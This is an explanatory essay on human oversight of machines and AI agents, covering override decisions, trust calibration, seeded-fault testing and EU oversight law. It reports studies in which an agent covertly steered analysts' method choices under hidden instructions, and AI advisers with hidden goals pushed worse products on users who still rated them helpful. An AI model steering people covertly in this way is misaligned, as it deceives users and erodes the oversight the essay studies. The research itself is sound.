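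Asking supervisors to make fewer, larger decisions is not enough, as Yan's second group showed. Each decision also has to include something the supervisor knows enough to judge. A plan may lack this if the agent's training has made its plans pleasant to skim.

For the shared folder, the developer could state the limits in the request, approve the plan and leave the individual commands to the check. The agent would then stop once, before the deletion, and show a list of the files with their owners' names. A developer who had forgotten to mention the colleague would have a good chance of noticing the name in the list. If the agent moved the files to a holding folder for a month instead of deleting them, the colleague could still get them back.

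## Overruling the machine

A developer who spots a colleague's name on the agent's list and cancels the deletion is right to overrule the agent, because the developer knows about the report and the agent has no information about it. An override is justified when the supervisor has information the machine lacks and gives it the right weight. Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override, since the machine's decision may be better. Deferral rules set in advance can't take the supervisor's extra information into account, so the supervisor has to weigh it in each case.

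### How much a cue should count

Suppose the hospital robot's software puts the risk that a corridor is unsafe this morning at 5%. The supervisor then sees a builders' notice on the corridor door. Such a notice hangs there on half of all unsafe mornings but on only 5% of safe ones, so it is ten times likelier under danger. Bayes' rule gives the new risk:

new odds of danger = old odds × how many times likelier the cue is under danger

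The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. A 5% risk means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The notice raises the odds to 10 to 19, a risk of 10/29, or about 34%.

Counting mornings gives the same answer. Of 2,000 mornings, 100 are unsafe and 1,900 are safe. The notice is up on 50 of the unsafe mornings and 95 of the safe ones, so 50 of the 145 mornings with a notice are unsafe. A supervisor who stops the robot on all 145 prevents 50 accidents and makes 95 needless stops. Stopping is worthwhile if an accident is more than 95/50 = 1.9 times as bad as a needless stop.

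All of this assumes that the software's estimate didn't already include the information in the notice. If the software uses the builders' calendar, its estimate already includes the building work and would have been about 0.5% without it. The risk is then still 5%, and stopping is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a needless stop. The software may also have used part of the information, such as the fact that builders are somewhere on that floor. The notice might then be only three times as likely when there is danger as when there isn't.

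| What the software already used | Risk once the supervisor sees the notice | Stopping pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the building work | 34% | 1.9 needless stops |
| Part of it | 14% | 6.3 needless stops |
| All of it | 5% | 19 needless stops |

If an accident delays work by an hour and a needless stop delays it by six minutes, a miss is ten times as bad as a needless stop. The supervisor should then stop the robot in the first two cases and let it go on in the third. The figure of ten for the strength of the cue can be a rough guess, because with these delays even a cue that is twice as likely when there is danger as when there isn't justifies stopping, provided the software didn't have it. Knowing what information the software used matters much more than knowing the cue's exact strength.

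A supervisor can test whether the machine has taken a cue into account by changing the cue and seeing whether the machine's estimate changes. If the supervisor enters the building work in the calendar and the estimate stays at 5%, the software probably doesn't read the calendar. People often skip this step. The test-track drivers who saw the garbage bag and didn't move their hands in effect assumed that the car had taken it into account.

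The absence of a cue is also evidence. If the door has no notice and the software lacks this information, the risk falls from 5% to about 2.7%. A supervisor can use this to let a robot continue when it would otherwise have stopped as a precaution.

### Radiologists and the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts combine a machine's estimate with their own information. They had 227 professional radiologists judge how likely patients were to have certain chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image, so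 it lacked the clinical history.

The researchers compared each answer with the average judgement of five chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Giving them the patient's history reduced their average deviation from the specialists by 4%.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they hadn't ignored it. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) blames doctors for not knowing when to defer, and notes that they often overrode confident predictions.

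Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two errors best fit the data. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 5% risk of a condition before anyone looks at the image, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely to appear if the patient has the condition. The AI reports evidence of the same strength. If the AI has found something the radiologist missed, and the two findings are independent, the odds rise sixteenfold and the risk is 46%. If it has only detected the same shadow, the odds rise fourfold and the risk is 17%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence too little weight, and doesn't consider whether it overlaps with their own, might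 multiply the odds by four for their own finding and by two for the AI's. They would estimate the risk at 30% in both cases, which is too low if the AI has found something new and too high if it hasn't.

Accurate advice can make a decision worse when someone counts the same evidence twice, because they can go too far and change a decision that was right. The researchers show that someone who merely gives the AI too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change is improved.

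Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. Many more should go to radiologists with AI if they correctly combined its predictions with their own. But even an ideal combination would be only modestly more accurate than the AI alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88, and the AI scored 0.85.

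The specialists who set the standard could be wrong about a patient, though the results held up when the standard was constructed in several other ways. The specialists had also read the clinical history, which made the comparison harder for the AI and may have made the history look more useful than it is. The AI is an academic model from 2019, so its rank among radiologists is a poor guide to how current systems would rank.

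### Call workers with a faulty score

People can also overrule a machine well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records about the family. The tool labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

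The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zeros in error, so the calculation could be missing a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score that workers had seen.

The tool influenced the workers' decisions. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. But they overruled it more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.

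These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When workers investigated a call in this range with an understated score, the county later provided services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for other calls in the range.

The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. A caller's account of a dangerous home could have led them to investigate regardless of the score. Such an override is still useful, but it means the study doesn't prove that people can detect faulty scores. The workers were also much worse at correcting scores that overstated the risk. Except among the highest scores, they investigated those calls about as often as calls with a correct score.

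De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the call and look up the original records. The tool was supposed to have those records too, so they gave workers an advantage only because of the fault. The workers had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and the researchers don't know whether people hired later would do as well. The faults weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't establish which of these conditions mattered. But it covers real decisions about children, whom an experiment could not ethically have put at risk.

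### Adjusting only for what the machine lacks

People who have information an algorithm lacks often use it in the wrong cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, expected people to make their own prediction and then move a fixed fraction of the way towards the algorithm's, whether or not they had such information. They call this naïve advice weighting.

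Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 ice creams and 100 sandwiches. The manager knows that a street festival will add 60 ice-cream sales, so they predict 160. They also predict 60 sandwiches, but only on a hunch. If the manager averages their predictions with the algorithm's, they get 130 ice creams and 80 sandwiches. The best predictions were 160 and 100, so the manager adjusted the algorithm's ice-cream prediction too little and its sandwich prediction, which they had no good reason to change, too much.

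In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. As expected, they tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using a constant weight, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which features the algorithm used. This made it easier for them to tell when they knew something the algorithm had not used, and errors fell by 25%. A third experiment steered people away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced errors by 34%.

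The wording of the question matters for the same reason. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves that, when human judgement contains random error, predictions are more accurate if people are asked how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, rather than for a full forecast of their own. For example, a manager's full forecast of ice-cream sales includes mistakes about the effects of season and price, effects the algorithm may already handle well, while asking only for an adjustment leaves those mistakes out.

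The Allegheny County case shows a danger in this approach. A list of features would have included the family's past contact with child welfare, so a worker who adjusted only for missing features would have ignored anything in the records about that history, even though the tool had read it as zero. Supervisors therefore need to see the values the machine used as well as the names of its features. De-Arteaga and colleagues agree that showing the values might have exposed the fault, but they warn that workers might have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the records.

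### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A risk score is a single number, but a software agent also gives reasons and does much of the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026 as *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

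KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a study in which fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service raised the farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. This involved four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

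The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Because a coin flip determined that side, they would have chosen it 50% of the time if the agent had had no effect. If a share *s* of decisions followed the agent and the analysts made the rest without regard to it, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 86%, so *s* is 72%.

When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the agent influenced them.

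Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. The trial's 86% figure measures the agent's influence and is not an error rate or evidence of over-reliance. The analysts may have had no reason to override the agent, because they were new to the subject, the data were artificial, and the agent had the same files as they did. An analyst with no reason to prefer either option loses no accuracy by accepting the agent's choice.

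The influence can still affect the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent's side on the recommendation itself had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect of 17 percentage points. So an agent may influence a recommendation mainly through the choices that lead up to it, and, as KIberblick points out, a reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't find any. Without assigned sides, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many teams using the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement.

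There is still good reason to use the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. An analyst can benefit greatly from the agent's code and still want to choose the measure of productivity themselves.

The size of the effect may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers told the agent to take a side and used a single task. Almost a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

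A machine's influence leads people into error when it recommends a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. For each choice, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful.

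### Why the results differ

Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, call workers corrected some of its errors, and analysts mostly went along with it. A general tendency to trust or distrust machines can't explain all three. The participants differed in what they knew and in what the machine gave them:

| People | What they had that the machine lacked | What the machine gave them | What they did |
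|---|---|---|---|
| Call workers | The call, and records the tool had misread | A score | Overruled faulty scores more often than correct ones |
| Radiologists | The clinical history, when they received it | Probabilities | Moved towards the AI, but weighed it badly |
| Analysts | Very little | Arguments, code and results | Mostly took its side |

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of the first difference. In its model, the benefit of advice is what the advice adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The penalty depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The model assumes that people treat the overlapping part as new evidence, as the radiologists did.

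When the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even people who combine information badly benefit from its advice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When it is high, either the person or the AI should decide alone. Better technology doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, which stays about the same if the AI improves but keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. Amin and colleagues also conclude that a sufficiently good AI will eventually do better alone than with a person's help, unless people learn to use its advice better.

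The theory fits the radiologists well because it includes the error they made. It explains less about the analysts, because their decisions had no right answer and the agent influenced them by argument. Timing may matter more for them. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one on 77% of decisions, and compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal people hear pulls their later judgement towards it. The call workers, by contrast, could weigh the caller's account against the score.

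These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, including the stakes and the age of the technology. To test them, an experiment would have to vary the overlap, or whether the person or the machine answers first, while keeping the task the same.

### Should the supervisor decide first?

If the problem is that people see the agent's view first, the obvious remedy is for them to form their own view beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues proposed this for agents, and KIberblick advises readers to note which way they lean before they write a prompt.

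The analyst trial gives only limited support for forming a view before hearing the agent's. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time, so having a view first protected only a minority. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when the agent agreed with them. These analysts had also chosen to take a side, and people told to take one might hold it less firmly. Writing it down might make them hold it more firmly, but the trial didn't test this.

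In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, thirty-five radiologists judged fifty patients without the AI and then judged them again with its predictions. The researchers report that their main findings held across designs, so an independent first reading was apparently not enough to make the predictions useful. Double counting would explain this, because the radiologist's first view and the AI's prediction both already include the evidence from the X-ray. Deciding first keeps the two judgements separate but doesn't help the radiologist combine them. The shop manager also had a complete forecast of their own, and averaged it with the algorithm's.

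For questions with a right answer, supervisors would do better to write down what they have noticed that the machine may not know. They can then check whether the machine's estimate already includes those things and adjust only for what is missing. The hospital supervisor would write "builders' notice on the door" instead of "the corridor is probably unsafe". Such a list takes less time than a full judgement, and the supervisor can check it against the machine's inputs. If the list is empty, the supervisor usually has no grounds for an override, unless the machine has obviously misread something, such as a family history full of zeros.

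Supervisors need a different approach when more than one option is defensible, because they may want the decision to reflect their own priorities even if the machine has made no mistake. It makes sense for them to write down a preference first, so that there is at least a record of whether the agent changed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest that agents could make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. In their trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and on 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Supervisors can't do this for every small choice in an hour's work, so the researchers advise teams to agree in advance which decisions need an independent judgement and to set aside time for those.

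## Testing the supervision and revising trust

A team can agree on which decisions need a human judgement and still not know whether that judgement catches anything. To find out, it has to measure how many dangerous cases get past both the machine and the supervisor:

joint miss rate = machine's miss rate × supervisor's miss rate on the cases the machine misses

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital robot fails to detect 10% of the obstacles in its path, and its supervisor fails to notice 20% of them. Multiplying the two gives 2%, but this is the joint miss rate only if the supervisor's misses have nothing to do with the robot's. If most of the obstacles that the robot misses are panes of very clean glass, the supervisor may miss 90% of those too, and then 9% of all obstacles get past both. These are the numbers for three supervisors and 1,000 obstacles:

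| Supervisor | Misses among the 100 the robot misses | Misses among the 900 the robot detects | Supervisor's overall miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated to the robot's | 20 | 180 | 20% | 2% |
| Shares the robot's blind spot | 90 | 110 | 20% | 9% |
| Strong where the robot is weak | 5 | 195 | 20% | 0.5% |

All three supervisors would get the same score on a general test of alertness, although the second lets through 18 times as many obstacles as the third. To tell them apart, a test has to use cases the machine misses. Anthropic could do this with its 1,053 testers because it knew which commands were dangerous.

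### Planting faults

A reliable machine fails too rarely for its real failures to test a supervisor, so a company can insert errors on purpose, called seeded faults, and measure whether the supervisor catches them. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test for staff who review automated decisions. As one option, it describes "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives a reviewer deliberately misleading information to check that the review is meaningful. The guidance also advises organisations to log when reviewers challenge a decision and what they considered.

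A seeded fault must do no harm if the supervisor misses it. The hospital could show a supervisor a planned route through a closed corridor, with the robot set to stop by itself before it reaches the corridor. A company could give its clerk an invoice with a false account number and block the payment at the bank.

Seeded faults should come from the suspect zone, where the machine is confident and wrong. If the machine raises an alarm at the fault, the test only measures how well the supervisor responds to alarms. Faults should also be rare, because a supervisor who meets one in every tenth case will look harder than on a normal day, and the test will overstate their performance. It is fair to tell supervisors that tests happen, but not when. The record should include whether the supervisor acted in time as well as whether they noticed the fault, since the Volvo drivers who crashed had seen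 the obstacle.

Seeded faults give a misleading catch rate when they all resemble known failures. Suppose a company plants 20 faults modelled on past incidents, and its reviewer catches 18 of them, or 90%. In the same month the reviewer finds nine real errors. If the reviewer catches 90% of real errors too, there were ten, and only one got through. But suppose half of the real errors are of a kind nobody has recorded, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those and 90% of the rest. The true catch rate is then 50%, so there were 18 real errors and nine got through.

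Supervisors make this worse by learning which faults the tests use. After a year of tests with false account numbers, a clerk will be very good at spotting them. It helps to have someone with different knowledge, such as a porter or an engineer from another site, invent some of the faults, and to report the catch rate for these separately. If supervisors catch far fewer of these faults than familiar ones, the overall rate is probably too optimistic. It may still be too optimistic if the gap is small, because the tests include only faults that somebody thought of.

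### How much a clean record proves

A supervisor who catches all 30 seeded faults in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three: after *n* trials without a miss, the miss rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

The rule takes the highest plausible miss rate to be the one at which a supervisor would still have a 5% chance of missing nothing in *n* trials. If the true miss rate is *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

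Proving a low miss rate therefore takes many trials. A limit of 1% requires 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in 100 trials raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%. A company that plants one fault a week would need almost six years to reach 300 trials, and by then it will probably have replaced the machine. Pooling the results of several supervisors is faster, but a good average can hide one supervisor who misses many faults.

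The same arithmetic gives the number of clean checks needed to justify trusting the machine. In the invoice example, checking cost more than it saved when fewer than one payment in 150 was wrong. A clerk who recognised every wrong payment would need 450 clean checks to establish that a group of suppliers was below that rate, and one who recognised only 60% of them would need 750.

All of this assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases to which the conclusion applies. If the hospital robot completes 1,000 runs without a failure, its failure rate on runs like those is probably below 0.3%. If only ten of those runs went past the glass partition, its failure rate there could still be as high as about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is slightly too cautious for small samples.) If builders put up the partition after the 1,000 runs, the failure rate there could be anything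 up to 100%, and another 10,000 clean runs through the old wing would not narrow that range.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. To count errors the same way, two people review the same work without talking to each other:

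estimated number of errors = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

Comparing two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed, without seeded faults or a list of the correct answers. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a month of the robot's delivery records, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found half of the errors A found. If B also found half of all the errors, the total is 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

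The estimate is too low when the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose there are another 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, such as deliveries to a ward that moved without either of them knowing. The reviewers still find 20 and 15 errors, with ten in common, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is now 50. Errors that both reviewers find hard to spot also lower the estimate, but by less. If we treat the testers in Anthropic's test as one reviewer and the automated check as the other, the formula would estimate that 35 dangerous commands got past both, when the real number was 110.

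The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. It is more trustworthy when the reviewers have different information, for example when a porter who knows the building is paired with an engineer who knows the software. Two engineers who agree about everything may have found all the errors or missed the same ones, and we can't tell which from their overlap.

### Does the team beat its better member?

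A supervisor who catches some errors may still do more harm than good by overruling the machine when it was right. To find out, a company has to compare the results of the machine alone, the person alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that reported all three.

They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. Human-AI teams did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

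The average combines two opposite results. Where the person was better than the AI, the team beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's tasks, in which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
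| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird teams came close to that limit, while the review teams were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible but still a guess.

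Teams did worse than their better member when choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They did significantly better when creating something, such as a text or an image, than when choosing, but their gain over the better member on creative tasks (*g* = 0.19) could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The same researchers have since built a review that updates itself, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results for 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies didn't test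 the AI alone. The two reviews cover different studies and their confidence intervals overlap, so they don't show that teams have become worse.

The new review also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier review had only three such experiments, too few to tell. The finding fits the case for handing over whole classes of work instead of reviewing every answer. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may also have made errors that nobody has found.

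These findings may not fully apply to supervisors. In more than 95% of the systems in the first review, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, which is more like a radiologist using an AI's prediction than someone who leaves a robot alone and steps in occasionally. The experiments also mostly scored average performance, whereas a supervisor may be worth having to prevent a few very serious errors, even if the supervisor slightly lowers the average. Still, if the machine is better overall, a company that adds a human reviewer should expect the team to do worse than the machine alone unless it has evidence that the reviewer steps in at the right moments.

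### What one error should do to trust

Tests and everyday work both produce evidence that should change how far a supervisor trusts the machine. In Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments, operators of a simulated process plant based their trust in the automation mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

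When operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted its other functions less, but their trust in a separate component of the same plant did not fall. They were more discriminating than the people in Foroughi's and Biswas's experiments, who seemed to judge several displays or tasks as a whole.

Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the task. Operators had to heat milk to between 70 and 85 °C, using a pump they could set by hand or leave on automatic. In some conditions the pump ran 10% faster than requested, or its display showed a rate 10% too high. In others, these errors were random. Failures in these newer experiments had fairly small effects on trust, which recovered after a period without errors. The first of these experiments had only 12 participants, so it isn't clear whether people have become more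 tolerant of automation or the samples differed.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that earlier research generally found that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Much of this difference is justified, because a failure can be stronger evidence about a machine's reliability than a success. Suppose a supervisor is unsure whether a machine is right 99% or 90% of the time. A success is only 1.1 times as likely if the rate is 99%, while a failure is ten times as likely if it is 90%, so it takes about 24 successes to offset one failure.

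After a failure, where the supervisor lowers trust matters more than by how much. If the hospital robot completes 500 runs and then hits the glass partition on its third trip past it, its overall failure rate is still about 0.2%, but it has failed at the partition one time in three. Trust should fall sharply for that corridor and hardly at all for the old wing. It should also fall for anything that depends on the same faulty information. The robot uses the same lidar map to plan its route and set its speed, so the supervisor should trust both less near glass but has no reason to trust the lock on its medicine drawer any less. The operators in Muir and Moray's study extended their distrust to the whole component but not to other components. That is a reasonable rule of thumb when parts of one component share their inputs, but it would fail for two separate components that rely on the same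 sensor.

Trust can also rise for bad reasons. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less the more they trusted it, so as trust grows, operators gather less of the evidence that could correct it. In the study with two failures in 40 minutes, people who overlooked a failure tended to become more confident. An increase in trust should therefore be based on checks and seeded faults, because a month with no reported failures may only mean that nobody was looking for them.

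### When an update should reset trust

An update can fix a machine's old errors and introduce new ones, which can make a supervisor's knowledge of where it fails out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor will now accept wrong advice about these patients because she still trusts the AI's predictions for them.

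The researchers tested this with a web game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice lost 16. Players could also have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. Accepting all the advice also earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%.

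For some players the update was compatible, meaning the AI made no new errors. For example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, the updated AI failed on objects it used to get right. The compatible update raised the team's earnings. After the incompatible one, teams earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, because players had to relearn where the AI failed.

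The game's payoffs show why the loss can be so large. This illustration covers 100 objects and assumes that the player knew the old errors perfectly:

| AI version | AI's accuracy | What the player does | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, wrong on 20 blue squares | 80% | Accepts everything except blue squares | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, wrong on 15 of those squares | 85% | The same | $3.20 |
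| Incompatible update, wrong on 15 other objects | 85% | The same | $0.20 |
| Either update, after the player has learned its errors | 85% | Accepts everything except those 15 objects | $3.40 |

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The incompatible update in the table scores 65 out of 80, or 81%. Real updates can be much less compatible. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions scored better overall, but their compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%. At 40%, the new version failed on 60% of the cases in which a user had good reason to trust the old one.

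Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. Up to a point, this makes an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that, further gains in compatibility reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to individual users, since a new error matters most to the people who often encounter that kind of case.

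A supervisor usually can't influence the training but can find out what changed. If the company has kept its old cases with the correct outcomes, it can run the new version on them and list the new errors. Trust can carry over for the kinds of cases where the new version does as well as the old one. If 300 of these cases produce no new errors, that indicates a new-error rate below about 1% for similar cases. Kinds of cases where new errors cluster belong in the suspect zone. Those already in the zone should stay there until tests show that the update fixed the problem.

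Without such a comparison, the supervisor should treat the updated functions like a new machine and return to the original rate of checking. A new model, a new sensor or a changed threshold for asking for help justifies this, even if the release notes describe improvements. A redesigned screen justifies it only if it changes what the supervisor can see. A change in the surroundings, such as the glass partition, can matter as much as new software. Earlier seeded-fault test results also no longer apply, because the joint miss rate depends on which cases the machine misses, and the update has changed those.

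### Training the person with the machine

If knowing one machine well is valuable, perhaps the supervisor should be there while it learns. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that people who work with opaque autonomous systems, above all in the military, should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with assault dogs. A handler can't see into the dog's mind but has trained with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave.

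Under this proposal, future handlers take part from the training phase on. They get to know the training data and the errors the system makes during training, and they try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler decides whether the system is safe and lawful to use, and is responsible for what it does. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining.

Trying to break the system is the most promising part. It reveals failures that a manual wouldn't list and lets the handler experience them. Experiencing failures changed drivers' behaviour more than descriptions did. Involving handlers in retraining would also help with the problem Bansal and colleagues describe, since the handlers would hear about new errors before meeting them at work.

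The reliance on intuition is less convincing. A nervous dog shows that it is nervous, but a robot gives no sign that it is in its blind spot. A handler can at most learn to recognise dangerous conditions, such as new glass. Wood acknowledges that machines fail for different reasons than animals do, and that one fault may affect a whole network of them at once. Handlers may also become complacent as they get used to a machine. A handler who learned from the same training data as the machine may come to overlook the same things, which would raise the joint miss rate.

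Another risk is that handlers become attached to their robots. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve one, which defeats the purpose of using robots to keep soldiers out of danger. One suggested remedy is to pair the handler with the software and treat the vehicle it runs on as replaceable.

Wood offers the proposal as a sketch and leaves its practical details to later work. It also takes a great deal of human time, which makes it hard to reconcile with one person supervising many machines. An experiment could randomly assign some supervisors to joint training and give others the same hours of ordinary practice. Both groups would then face deliberately planted faults, including kinds that never came up in training, before and after an update. If the jointly trained supervisors did better only on the familiar faults, the joint training would have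 taught them only to recognize those faults.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build the measures into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

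As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the rule disproportionate. Two confirmations give less protection than they seem to if both people look at the same blurred picture, because their errors are not independent, which is also why capture-recapture fails.

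None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). These systems have certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It handles machinery separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

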